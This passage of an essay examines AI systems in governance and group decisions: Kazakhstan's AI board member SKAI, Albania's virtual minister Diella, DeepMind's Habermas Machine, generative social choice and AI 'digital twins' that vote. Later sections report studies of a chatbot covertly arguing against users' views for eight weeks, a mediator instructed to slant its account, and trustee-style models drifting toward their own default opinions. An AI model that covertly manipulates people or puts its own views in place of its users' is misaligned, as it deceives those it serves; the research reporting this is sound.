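The risk of a successful challenge may be small. Only a shareholder, or a director who was absent or voted against, can contest a board decision, and the fund's only shareholder is the government that chose SKAI. But the board sets the terms of large bond issues and the price of shares, and investors dislike even remote doubts about such decisions. Ospanov advises investors to seek written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision because SKAI took part.

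Kazakhstan's general law on AI has since taken effect, on 18 January 2026. It includes rules on responsibility, according to PwC's *Президент подписал Закон «Об искусственном интеллекте»* (2025). Ospanov, writing a month after the president signed the law, still treated AI as having no legal capacity or liability.

### Who answers for the vote

A human director who neglects the job risks a lawsuit, dismissal and a damaged reputation. SKAI has no money to pay damages and would lose nothing if dismissed. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias named this kind of problem the "responsibility gap". It arises when a machine causes harm that its makers and users could not foresee or control well enough to deserve blame.

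On a board of eight, at least four people have voted for anything that passes and can answer for it, so the gap is narrower than it first appears. Refusals are more difficult. If four people support an investment, three oppose it and SKAI votes against it, the tie blocks an investment that most of the people on the board wanted. The three opponents can defend their own votes, but they would have lost without SKAI, and nobody can answer for SKAI's vote.

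One remedy is to make the operator liable for SKAI's vote as if it were the operator's own, which would give shareholders a defendant with assets. The Astana International Financial Centre, a zone with its own company law, already lets legal entities serve as directors, so an AI system's operator could in principle hold such a seat there openly. But an operator who has to answer for a vote will want to control it, and if that operator is the fund's management, management gains a second vote on the board that is supposed to supervise it. Making nobody liable avoids this problem but leaves shareholders with nobody to sue over the vote. An adviser without a vote raises neither problem, because the directors who follow its advice remain responsible for their own votes.

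### Albania's minister and the prime minister's signature

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, Albania's portal for online government services. In September, Rama presented it as a cabinet member who would oversee all public procurement. Tirana Times reports that he promised tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption" and the minister would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

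The legal form was more modest, with President Bajram Begaj appointing Rama as prime minister and giving him direct responsibility for Diella in Article 3 of the same decree. The decrees on the new cabinet covered 16 ministries and a virtual one, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*. The opposition objected to the prime minister's responsibility for the virtual ministry.

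Albania's constitution allows anyone eligible to sit in parliament to become a minister, and only adult citizens are eligible. Gazment Bardhi, who led the opposition Democratic Party's group in parliament, so had an obvious basis for calling Diella's status unconstitutional. The government can reply that a human is legally responsible. This is a fair answer to the constitutional objection, but it weakens the political claim that Albania has taken procurement out of politicians' hands. If Prime Minister Rama is responsible for everything Diella does, then Diella is a tool at his disposal, and politicians still control procurement.

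The Albanian arrangement is better than the Kazakh one in one respect, because parliament knows whom to question. But a prime minister cannot follow thousands of tenders. Someone who loses a contract unfairly needs an answer from whoever scored the bids, and the decree does not help them find out who that was.

### What Diella decides

A year after the appointment, the government was still describing AI in procurement as a plan. In October 2026, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, announced that its use would begin that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026). *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* (2026), from the government's press office, the Media and Information Agency, gives autumn of the following year as the target. Whichever date is right, Diella probably decided few tenders, if any, in its first year as minister for procurement.

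The announcements of November 2026 differ on the role of AI in public procurement. According to 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026), a report on a speech in Paris, Rama aimed to have procurement done entirely with AI. A week later, on 17 November, he presented a new system in which a specialised state body buys on behalf of ministries. The headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026) says that everything would pass through Diella. The government's summary of the same event, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026), says that technology will support every step and humans will still make the decisions.

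The more specific descriptions fit the second version. *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (Koha Jonë, 2026) reports that AI will analyse risk, and *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Vizion Plus, 2026) reports that Diella will help businesses. A second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella, according to *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026). These are all advisory roles, and the software's influence will depend on whether officials still look closely at bids it has marked as safe.

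On the day of the launch, the virtual minister Diella presented the new system in a video message, according to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). The video shows an AI character announcing the government's policy. Public appearances like this are not evidence that software chose any part of that policy or ranked any bids.

Rama also claimed that procedures without competition had fallen by 92.3%, according to a Vizion Plus headline that day. That is an improvement if the figure is right, but AI was due to enter procurement that autumn at the earliest, so most of the fall must have had other causes.

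### An honest program in a rigged tender

The agency that built Diella is at the centre of a procurement scandal. The National Agency for Information Society, or AKSHI, runs the e-Albania portal and much of the state's other software. On 16 December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced charges against eight officials and businessmen over at least twelve procurement procedures, according to the Wikipedia article *AKSHI public procurement scandal*. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reported that a court had placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. The charges are unproven and concern AKSHI's tenders, and nothing in these reports suggests that anyone tampered with Diella.

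The alleged method bears on what Rama promised. According to Tirana Times, prosecutors say that suspects used threats and violence to make competing companies withdraw their complaints, and they accuse three businessmen of sham bids and fictitious invoices. Even a program that scored the remaining bids impartially would have given the contract to the company that the conspirators had chosen in advance, because the alleged threats targeted the other bidders, not the evaluator.

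Software could still help detect suspicious bidding. The new system will link more than 40 state registers, according to 24 ore's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). Comparing them might reveal that two supposed rivals have the same owner, or that a company always bids and never wins. This is a better argument for AI in procurement than immunity to bribes. The program would not need a ministerial title, but someone would have to act on its warnings, including any about the agency that maintains it.

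24 ore's *OCCRP*, a summary of reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, calls it a paradox that an agency under investigation for rigging tenders created Diella, the virtual minister meant to clean them up. The people who choose Diella's criteria, feed it documents or decide which warnings reach an official could still be bribed, even though Diella itself cannot.

### Impartiality and the record that would test it

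Both governments justify their use of AI on grounds of impartiality, and neither needs to claim that software has interests of its own that deserve a vote. According to the Kazakh government's release, SKAI provides accurate and independent analysis that reduces human influence on decisions. This argument has some merit. Tokayev said that people associate the fund with bureaucracy, inefficiency and corruption, and that 57% of its non-competitive procurement consists of deals between its own companies. A program has no relatives to favor. It can apply the same test to every bidder and, unlike an official, repeat the test later for an auditor.

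However, a program can treat all bidders alike and still depend entirely on its operator. Polovinko's complaint about secret prompts and Ospanov's about human operators both concern this dependence. A human director who receives a dishonest instruction may refuse it or tell others about it, whereas the same instruction to SKAI leaves a line of text that investigators can use only if someone keeps it.

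A public record could settle most of the dispute over SKAI. For each matter before the board, the fund would need to publish how SKAI and each director voted and who signed on SKAI's behalf. It would also need to store the version of the model, its instructions and the papers it received. Unanimous votes would reveal little. If SKAI matched the chair in ten contested votes out of ten, the odds against coincidence would be about a thousand to one, but SKAI might have followed the chair or both might have judged well. An auditor could run the stored system again on the same papers with every sign of the chair's opinion removed, and a change in SKAI's votes would show that it had been following the chair.

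For Diella, the equivalent would be a log of each tender that records the software's output, when it appeared, the official's decision and the official's name. Officials who never depart from the output are in effect letting the software decide. If they would have made the same decisions without it, Diella has no effect on the outcome. The log would also let a losing bidder name the responsible official in an appeal. Publishing the full scoring criteria before a tender closes might help bidders to game them, so some details would have to wait until after the award. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding the rest, since a government that promises tenders free from corruption has much to gain from letting others check them.

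## AI systems that draft a text for a group to agree on

A drafter can shape a decision without holding an office or casting a vote. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, to write statements that group members then rank. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will come to agree. The researchers tested how people received its texts in controlled experiments, which the governments behind SKAI and Diella did not do with their systems.

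### From private opinions to a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure. Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom took up a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spent about 15 minutes on it:

1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
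2. A language model drafted many candidate statements for the group as a whole.
3. A second model read each member's opinion and predicted how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings with a voting rule, which selected the statements to show the group.
5. The members ranked these statements themselves, and the same rule picked a winner.
6. Each member privately wrote a critique of the winner. The system drafted new statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and the members ranked those too.
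7. The members chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The procedure therefore contains two elections. The system first predicts how participants would vote on the drafts and uses this simulated election to choose which ones to show them. Participants then vote on those drafts, without ever seeing the ones that lost the simulated election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the simulated election mattered most for how strongly people endorsed the statements.

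### How the Schulze method breaks a cycle

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares options through chains of majorities. A chain leads from X to Y if a majority prefers X to the next option, a majority prefers that option to the one after it, and so on down to Y. A chain's strength is the number of voters in its smallest majority. X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X.

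The Schulze method resolves the majority cycle among the nine voters from the background section as follows:

| Pair | Strongest chain forward | Strongest chain back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 6 | B to C to A: 5 | A above B |
| A and C | A to B to C: 6 | C to A: 5 | A above C |
| B and C | B to C: 7 | C to A to B: 5 | B above C |

A wins. The rule overrides the weakest of the three majorities, the five voters against four who preferred C to A.

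The Schulze method suits a model that writes its own candidate texts because near-copies do not split the vote. Suppose the model produces two almost identical versions of A, and A's four supporters divide evenly between them. Under plurality, each version gets two first choices and B wins with three, whereas a version of A still wins under the Schulze method. This matters more here than in an ordinary election because a model that writes dozens of drafts will produce many near-copies.

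The impossibility theorems still apply to this rule. If the drafting model never writes B, C wins instead of A. The three voters who rank A last can also gain by lying. If they rank C first, C beats both rivals five to four, and they get their second choice instead of their last.

Mistakes in the predictions can have the same effect as lies. If the second model wrongly predicts that one of A's four supporters ranks C first, A second and B third, the simulated electorate has three voters of each type and the result is a perfect tie.

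### What the British experiments found

In all, 5,734 people took part in the experiments. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. These mediators were trained and promised a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator, and preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

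The machine's lead was modest, and it was over amateurs, not professional mediators. Neither side revised its text after criticism. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105, and participants preferred longer statements. They still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 outsiders found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

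In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people, members preferred the statement revised in response to their critiques to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People may simply favour a text they have worked on, so the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote critiques but only some of the new drafts took them into account. Members ranked the drafts that used the critiques above those that didn't.

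The researchers also measured whether groups ended up less divided, using the gap between the shares of members on each side of the question. A group of five split four to one scores 60 points, and one split three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person moving from the minority to the majority in one of every five groups. In the first of the three sets, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

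In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. Groups with a mediator did converge, including in rounds where a human mediator's statement won. A good summary may therefore help groups agree, whether a person or an AI writes it.

In April and May 2023, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the British population. It met for three one-hour sessions and heard no experts. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and agreement that Britain should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Participants weren't deciding anything in any of these discussions, so they had little reason to exaggerate their opinions or to resist a statement that went against their interests.

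### From five people to a thousand

By 2026, the system's designers were more cautious about it. Tessler and colleagues frame their assessment around what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. A democratic process should treat people equally, include as many of them as possible, and get them to think carefully, but existing methods usually achieve only two of these goals. Elections are equal and inclusive but involve little deliberation, while citizens' assemblies are equal and thoughtful but small. An AI system that can read a thousand opinions might achieve all three.

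Equality in the simulated election depends on how accurately the model predicts each person's rankings. If it is worse at predicting the rankings of people who write non-standard English, it represents their votes less accurately, even though the counting is fair. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes. The system prevented exact repeats among its drafts but did nothing else to make them represent a range of views.

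With a thousand participants, it is hard to check whether a statement fairly sums up their opinions or contains some that none of them expressed. A statement written to win the endorsement of so many people may also end up short and bland. One proposed solution is to work upwards in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI system would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the text at every stage.

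Working in stages has a known weakness, which is that a minority can prevail if its members sit in the right places. If every stage decides by simple majority, six people can decide for their table, six tables for their cluster, and six clusters for the whole group. The outcome could then rest with 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people, about a fifth of the residents. The Habermas Machine looks for wide endorsement rather than bare majorities, and random seating would make such a pattern very unlikely, though whoever assigns the seats would need oversight.

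Reluctance to take part may also limit the scale of these deliberations. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI-run assembly could therefore lose many of the people most likely to object to its methods, and its statements would look more widely acceptable than they are.

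### Whether the losers accept the result

A statement that wins 80% support still leaves a fifth of the group on the losing side. Political scientists call the losing side's acceptance of the outcome "losers' consent", and it is a practical measure of legitimacy. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen losers' consent without drafting a compromise.

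In one study, 181 Americans voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong priority for domestic applicants. Some participants first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Others saw a chart that placed interviewed participants by their predicted support for the proposal, and listened to clips of at least three who differed. The rest did both or neither. Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them.

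The display raised people's trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and their understanding of how the group had reached it by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06). Support for the proposals themselves barely changed, so people had not simply changed their minds about them.

The display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not given an interview, but by only about 0.18 among those who had (0.71 minus an interaction of 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that the people who had been interviewed felt more invested and so took defeat harder. In a real assembly everyone who matters has contributed something, so the smaller figure may be the better estimate of the effect there.

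The decisions were also simulated. To make each loss believable, the researchers showed each participant a set of profiles whose average predicted support matched the announced result. Participants therefore saw a crowd that, on average, disagreed with them about the higher minimum wage. Their trust rose even though the researchers had arranged the result, and a survey of how much participants trust a process can't show whether that trust is justified. The voices were real, and hearing them may well be good for people, but an organiser with a preferred outcome could use the same display to win acceptance for it.

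### Several statements in place of one

When no single text can reconcile a group's views, an AI drafter can write several texts and give each view a fair share of the space. This approach, called generative social choice, resembles electing a committee, except that the candidates are all the statements anyone could write. In an early pilot with hundreds of participants, Sara Fish and colleagues used it to produce five statements meant to represent American opinion on how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

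To say what a due share is, they defined a standard called balanced justified representation. Suppose n people are to get k statements. Match each person to one statement on the list, so that every statement represents n/k people, rounded up or down where necessary. A group has a justified complaint if three things hold:

- It has at least n/k members.
- There is some possible statement that every member rates at or above a certain level.
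- Every member rates the statement they were matched with below that level.

A list meets the standard if some balanced matching leaves no group with a justified complaint.

Suppose 100 residents are choosing five statements about an empty plot of land. Sixty want housing, twenty want a park and twenty want a market. Each statement represents 100/5 = 20 people, so any twenty who agree can claim one. The housing supporters get three statements, which might cover rents, building heights and parking, and the park and market supporters get one each. If the residents had chosen each statement by majority vote, all five would have been about housing, and the park supporters would have had a justified complaint. A list with only one housing statement would also fail, because that statement could represent only twenty of the sixty housing supporters, and the other forty would have to accept statements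 about something else.

The standard has a strict cutoff, so nineteen park supporters would have no claim. It is also weaker than it sounds, because if even one of twenty park supporters is matched with a statement they like as much as the park, the other nineteen are too few to complain.

A simple procedure meets the standard if a model can predict without error how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and can always find the statement that would get a given rating from the most people. The procedure starts at the highest rating and finds the statement that would get that rating from the most people. If at least twenty people would give it that rating, the procedure adds the statement to the list, matches it with twenty of them and sets those people aside. If fewer than twenty would, it lowers the required rating by one step and continues with whoever is left.

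No group of twenty can end up with a justified complaint about a statement they all rate 5. Suppose one did. Each member would have been given a statement they rate below 5, so the procedure must have been working at a lower rating when it first set aside one of them. All twenty were therefore still waiting when it finished with rating 5. But it could not have finished, because the statement they all rate 5 still had at least twenty supporters at that rating.

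### PROSE and its tests

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the method to allow for the mistakes real models make and for statements of different lengths. They built a system called PROSE, for Proportional Slate Engine. An organiser gives it a word limit and some text from each person. Each person controls an equal share of the words. With 80 people and a 160-word limit, each share is two words, so a twenty-word statement needs ten supporters.

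PROSE uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to predict ratings and to write statements. Because GPT-4o did poorly at finding people who agreed with one another, the system first groups people whose texts are similar and then prompts GPT-4o for a statement they would all accept.

Boehmer and colleagues prove how far the guarantee weakens when the model makes errors. If the statements it finds have only 80% of the support of the best possible ones, a group needs to be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the usual size to be guaranteed representation. In the example of the empty plot, that means 25 people instead of 20. If the model's predicted ratings can be off by one point, the guarantee covers only groups whose members are missing out by more than two points. They also prove that no other method could do much better with a model that makes such errors. Using these results requires knowing how large the errors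 are, and nobody has yet established that for political opinions.

They tested PROSE on four collections of text. Three contained 80 patients' reviews of a drug, and the fourth contained comments by 41 people on how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared PROSE with four alternatives, including a version limited to five statements of any length and a single request to GPT-4o to write a proportional list.

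| Texts | Average rating, PROSE | Average rating, best alternative | Complaints upheld, PROSE | Complaints upheld, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 3.14 | 19% | 30% |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.28 | 14% | 23% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 3.20 | 10% | 17% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

Ratings from 1 to 6 show how well each person's matched statement suited them. The last two columns give the share of 100 sampled statements that a large enough group could justifiably have claimed. PROSE came first in every comparison, though on the obesity reviews its lead in average rating over the best alternative could easily be due to chance.

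No person rated any of these statements. GPT-4o, which also wrote them, scored them using a different and more elaborate prompt, so it may overlook the same things when scoring as when writing. For the obesity reviews, GPT-4o was also given only the topic and the word limit and told to guess what people might think. The resulting list scored 3.15, against 3.39 for PROSE, which used all 80 reviews. Either patients' opinions are easy to guess or the scores barely reflect whether a statement draws on them. Tessler and colleagues had participants rate the Habermas Machine's statements, and doing the same with patients here would settle the question.

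### Whether a common statement hides disagreement

Critics object that a system built to win endorsement treats disagreement as a defect. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) collects several versions of this objection from 2025. In one, Volpe argues that Habermas, after whom one such system is named, saw consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion, not its goal. Other critics worry that a polished text hides who lost what, and that participants cannot trace a phrase to the person whose opinion it reflects. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post published by Communications of the ACM, adds that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation, which a procedure without conversation leaves out.

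The designers reply that a group statement need not express a single view, since it can report that members agree on one thing and disagree on another. People may also endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every opinion in it. The designers' third reply is that the machine did not silence minorities. Tessler and colleagues measured how closely each text matched the two sides' opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the critiques.

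The evidence on minorities is the best of these replies, and it answers the crudest version of the objection. But it concerns only the wording of the text, not how people's opinions changed. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority side grew in 20% to 26%. Some dissenters may therefore have lost allies in the group even though the text included their views. That would be fine if a better argument had persuaded those allies, but the experiments can't distinguish persuasion by argument from the influence of a well-written text presented as everyone's view.

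Such a machine could report disagreement, as the reply on that subject describes, but the one in the experiments learned from people's rankings, so it would do so only when that was popular. Zaghouani proposes a design, which nobody has tested, that would require it. Every draft would include a line naming the remaining conflicts and a record of the opinions behind each clause, and participants could challenge a clause that misrepresents them.

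Generative social choice largely avoids the problem, because a list can contain a statement and its opposite. But a town council with five statements about an empty plot still has to choose what to build, and the sixty housing supporters will probably win that vote. A list seems better for finding out what people think, while a single statement makes more sense when the group has to sign one text, such as a party platform or a treaty.

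In either case, the output depends on choices that the participants did not make. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that each method produces its own more or less reasonable representation of the collective will, and that no collective will exists beforehand to be measured. They conclude that such texts should guide a group's thinking but never bind it. Tessler and colleagues agree that the output should be a proposal that people can revise, approve or reject.

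### The power of the drafter

Whoever drafts a proposal has some power over what the group chooses, because leaving out one option can change which of the others wins. A developer who decides what the drafting model learns to write has this power over every group that uses it. The organiser who words the question and picks the voting rule has some of it too. Participants can also influence the result. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) shows that a person can word an opinion to bias the mediator.

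A drafter can also change what people want, and research on AI persuasion gives some idea of how much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Elite debaters who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In another of the paper's experiments, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

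The AI systems' advantage came from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, debaters with extra coaching did as well as it did. A mediator that shows people a few statements of 126 words is closer to the restricted version, so it probably has no more influence over a single group than a skilled human drafter would.

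Attention also matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in everyday life. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fit the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved support for the policy by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that question. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved support by 21 points. The covert version failed largely because it had few chances to argue, since 40% of its targets never had a conversation in which the subject came up.

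A slanted mediator would not have that problem, because the group has gathered to discuss the subject on which the mediator is slanted. In the closest parallel, a smaller test in the same study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a balanced account or, as instructed, a favourable one. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert argument and half that of the open conversation, though the topics differed.

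Tessler and colleagues looked for this effect in their citizens' assembly and found no reliable link between the side a statement leaned towards and the direction the group moved. But they had only about 125 group discussions, so they could have missed a small effect.

A small effect could matter because one model might be used so widely. The slight biases of 100 human mediators would partly cancel out, whereas one model at 100 tables would be biased in the same direction at all of them. The organiser may then mistake the resulting agreement between tables for a finding about public opinion. Using models from several developers would help a little, although their errors are correlated too. A better check would be to randomly assign human mediators to some tables and see whether those groups agree on different statements.

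Participants could also have the right to put their own texts on the ballot. The AI system would then no longer be the only source of options, but using this right would not always help the people who did so. If the system offered the nine voters only A and C, the three who favour B would get C, their second choice. If those three added B to the ballot and voted honestly, A, which they like least, would win.

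## AI systems that speak and vote for individual people

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed a system he called augmented democracy. Every citizen would have a digital twin, a model built from their data to predict how they would vote on the bills before parliament. This would spare people most of the work that mediators still leave to them.

People have long been able to vote online, but few do. Madrid let residents decide how to spend €30 million, but only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. In Chile, a site that has invited the public to vote on Senate bills for more than a decade gets only a few thousand votes on each. Hidalgo argues in *Augmented Democracy* that people lack the time and attention for hundreds of decisions. He proposes giving each person a digital twin, software that predicts how its owner would vote. Owners would train their twins with questionnaires,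 reading habits or purchases, and correct wrong predictions. They would choose the prediction algorithm from an open market and could switch at any time. The first versions would be unofficial and non-binding, and Hidalgo thought the technology of the time was far from ready even for those.

### Predicting Brazilian voters

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested the idea in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (2024). During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website showed volunteers pairs of policies and asked which they preferred. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. In all, 267 people made 8,719 choices. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) six language models on the choices of half the participants. The models then predicted the other half's choices from each person's age,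 sex, education, location and political orientation.

The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time and the next best, GPT-3.5, 70.4%, where guessing would give 50%. A harder baseline to beat is the rule that people on the left always want Lula's policies and people on the right always want Bolsonaro's, which is roughly the assumption behind an election. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both policies came from the same programme, where the rule doesn't apply.

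However, these models were hardly twins of individual people, because they had no data on anyone's earlier choices. They would have made identical predictions for two women of the same age, town, education and politics.

The researchers also tried to recover the whole group's priorities from a small sample. They scored each policy by how often people chose it when it appeared. Scores from 5% of the participants explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%. But 5% of the group is just 13 people. They would have made about 425 choices, so each policy would have come up only about 13 times. Almost any sensible extra information would improve an estimate that noisy. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, adding predictions raised the figure by 7 to 10 percentage points.

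Gudiño-Rosero's 2026 thesis reprints these results without adding newer models, so they reflect the abilities of systems from 2023 and 2024. Current models would probably do better, though no model can infer from a few demographic facts how a person differs from similar people.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents that learned from people's choices with agents that followed people's descriptions of their preferences. For about three-quarters of participants, choices worked at least as well as descriptions. Yet many participants picked the agent that represented them less well. Those who picked the agent that followed their description mistakenly believed, on average, that it was the better one. This is a problem for Hidalgo's open market, which relies on owners to recognise a good algorithm.

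### How individual errors reach the total

A twin that is wrong 30% of the time might seem harmless in a large electorate, where mistakes could cancel out. Whether they do depends on how evenly they fall. Let s be the true share of people in favour of a bill, a the twins' accuracy for supporters and b their accuracy for opponents. The predicted share in favour is then

sa + (1 − s)(1 − b).

If 55% of voters favour a bill and the AI systems vote as their users would 70% of the time on both sides, the bill gets (0.55 × 0.7) + (0.45 × 0.3) = 52% of the vote. It still passes, but by a smaller margin. If accuracy is the same on both sides and above 50%, errors in a large electorate shrink the margin but don't reverse the result.

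If the twins are instead right about supporters 65% of the time and about opponents 80% of the time, the predicted share is 0.3575 + 0.09 = 44.75%, and the bill fails. Overall accuracy has risen slightly, to 71.75%, so this error can't be detected from that figure alone. Adding voters doesn't correct it either, because that removes only random error.

The Brazilian models had a related weakness. All six predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than people without a degree. Suppose every supporter in the example is a conservative and every opponent a liberal. On average, a conservative's twin then adds a net 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 votes to the conservative side, while a liberal's twin adds 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.6 to the liberal side, twice as much.

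Officials could correct the total by asking a random sample how they would really vote, which would reveal both accuracies. In the example, the corrected share is (0.4475 − 0.20) / (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.55, which matches the true share. But that sample would already be a decent poll, and the corrected figure would be a statistical estimate rather than a count of anyone's votes.

Each twin would do better to consult its owner when it is unsure, if its confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) reports that Small and colleagues found in 2023 that language models given a person's earlier votes predicted new ones accurately and with well-calibrated confidence. When confidence is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence turn out right.

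A model's own opinions can also bias the twin's errors, especially if the twin is supposed to judge what is good for its owner. Political theorists call a representative who follows people's wishes a delegate and one who uses independent judgment on their behalf a trustee. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four language models vote in both roles for 100 invented Americans. As trustees, the models estimated how each result would affect the person in the short and long run.

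Trustees that gave most weight to the long run moved towards the models' default opinions, which are those they express when they have no voter in mind. On contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its default opinions for 63% of voters when it acted as a delegate and 83% when it acted as a trustee. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The trustees also moved towards expert consensus on subjects such as vaccines and carbon emissions. The models' default opinions already matched the experts' on those subjects, so the experiment cannot show whether the shift came from good judgment or from a pull towards the default.

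### Voting rules that withstand errors

Some voting rules are less affected by bad predictions than others. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) created more than 50,000 AI voters from real voters' profiles and compared their ballots with the real ones. The 363 scenarios came from three US presidential elections and a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on how to spend 50,000 francs of public money. In the two-way US contests, the AI ballots matched the real ones 84.5% of the time. In Aarau, where residents spread ten points over at least three of 33 projects, agreement fell to 5.7%, measured by comparing projects two at a time. Agreement was 28% for a trial ballot in a survey before the vote.

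The winning projects matched more closely than the ballots did, depending on the rule used to select them. Towns usually fund projects in order of popularity until the money runs out. Aarau used the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among voters and spends each voter's share only on projects they support.

Suppose ten residents have 1,000 francs to spend. A concert costs 900 and has five supporters. Planting trees costs 300 and has four supporters, none of whom support the concert. A bicycle workshop also costs 300 and is supported by four of the concert's supporters. Under the usual rule, the concert wins and leaves too little for either of the other projects. If software misses two residents' support for the concert, the concert drops to three votes, and the trees and the workshop win instead.

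Under equal shares, each resident controls 100 francs. The concert's supporters have only 500 francs between them, so the concert fails whether or not the software overlooks two of them. The trees and the workshop each have four supporters, who can pay the 300 francs needed from their combined 400. The trees would win even if the software missed one of their supporters, because the other three have exactly 300.

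In Majumdar and colleagues' data, results under equal shares and a similar proportional rule had an average match of 69.9% with the real results, 31.6% higher than under the usual rule. The gap is partly because equal shares funds more projects. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that equal shares funded 17 projects in Aarau, where the usual rule would have funded 7. With the same number of winners counted under each rule, the advantage fell to 22.8%.

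This evidence on proportional rules comes from one town, and it doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, where there is nothing to share out. It also shows that representing a town as a whole is different from representing each resident. Aarau could have got most of the right projects from software that wrongly predicted nearly every resident's ballot. That might satisfy the town, but a resident who looked up their own predicted ballot would hardly feel represented.

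The AI ballots helped most when they stood in for people likely to abstain, such as those who distrust institutions or lack digital skills. These people would usually not vote otherwise, so even a poor prediction may add something. But some of them abstain on purpose, and an AI that votes for them anyway overrides that decision.

### Agents that deliberate while their users are away

When a digital twin only predicts a person's votes, someone else has to write the options. On *Habermolt*, a public website, AI representatives also write the options. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Its designers divide the process into representation, aggregation and revision.

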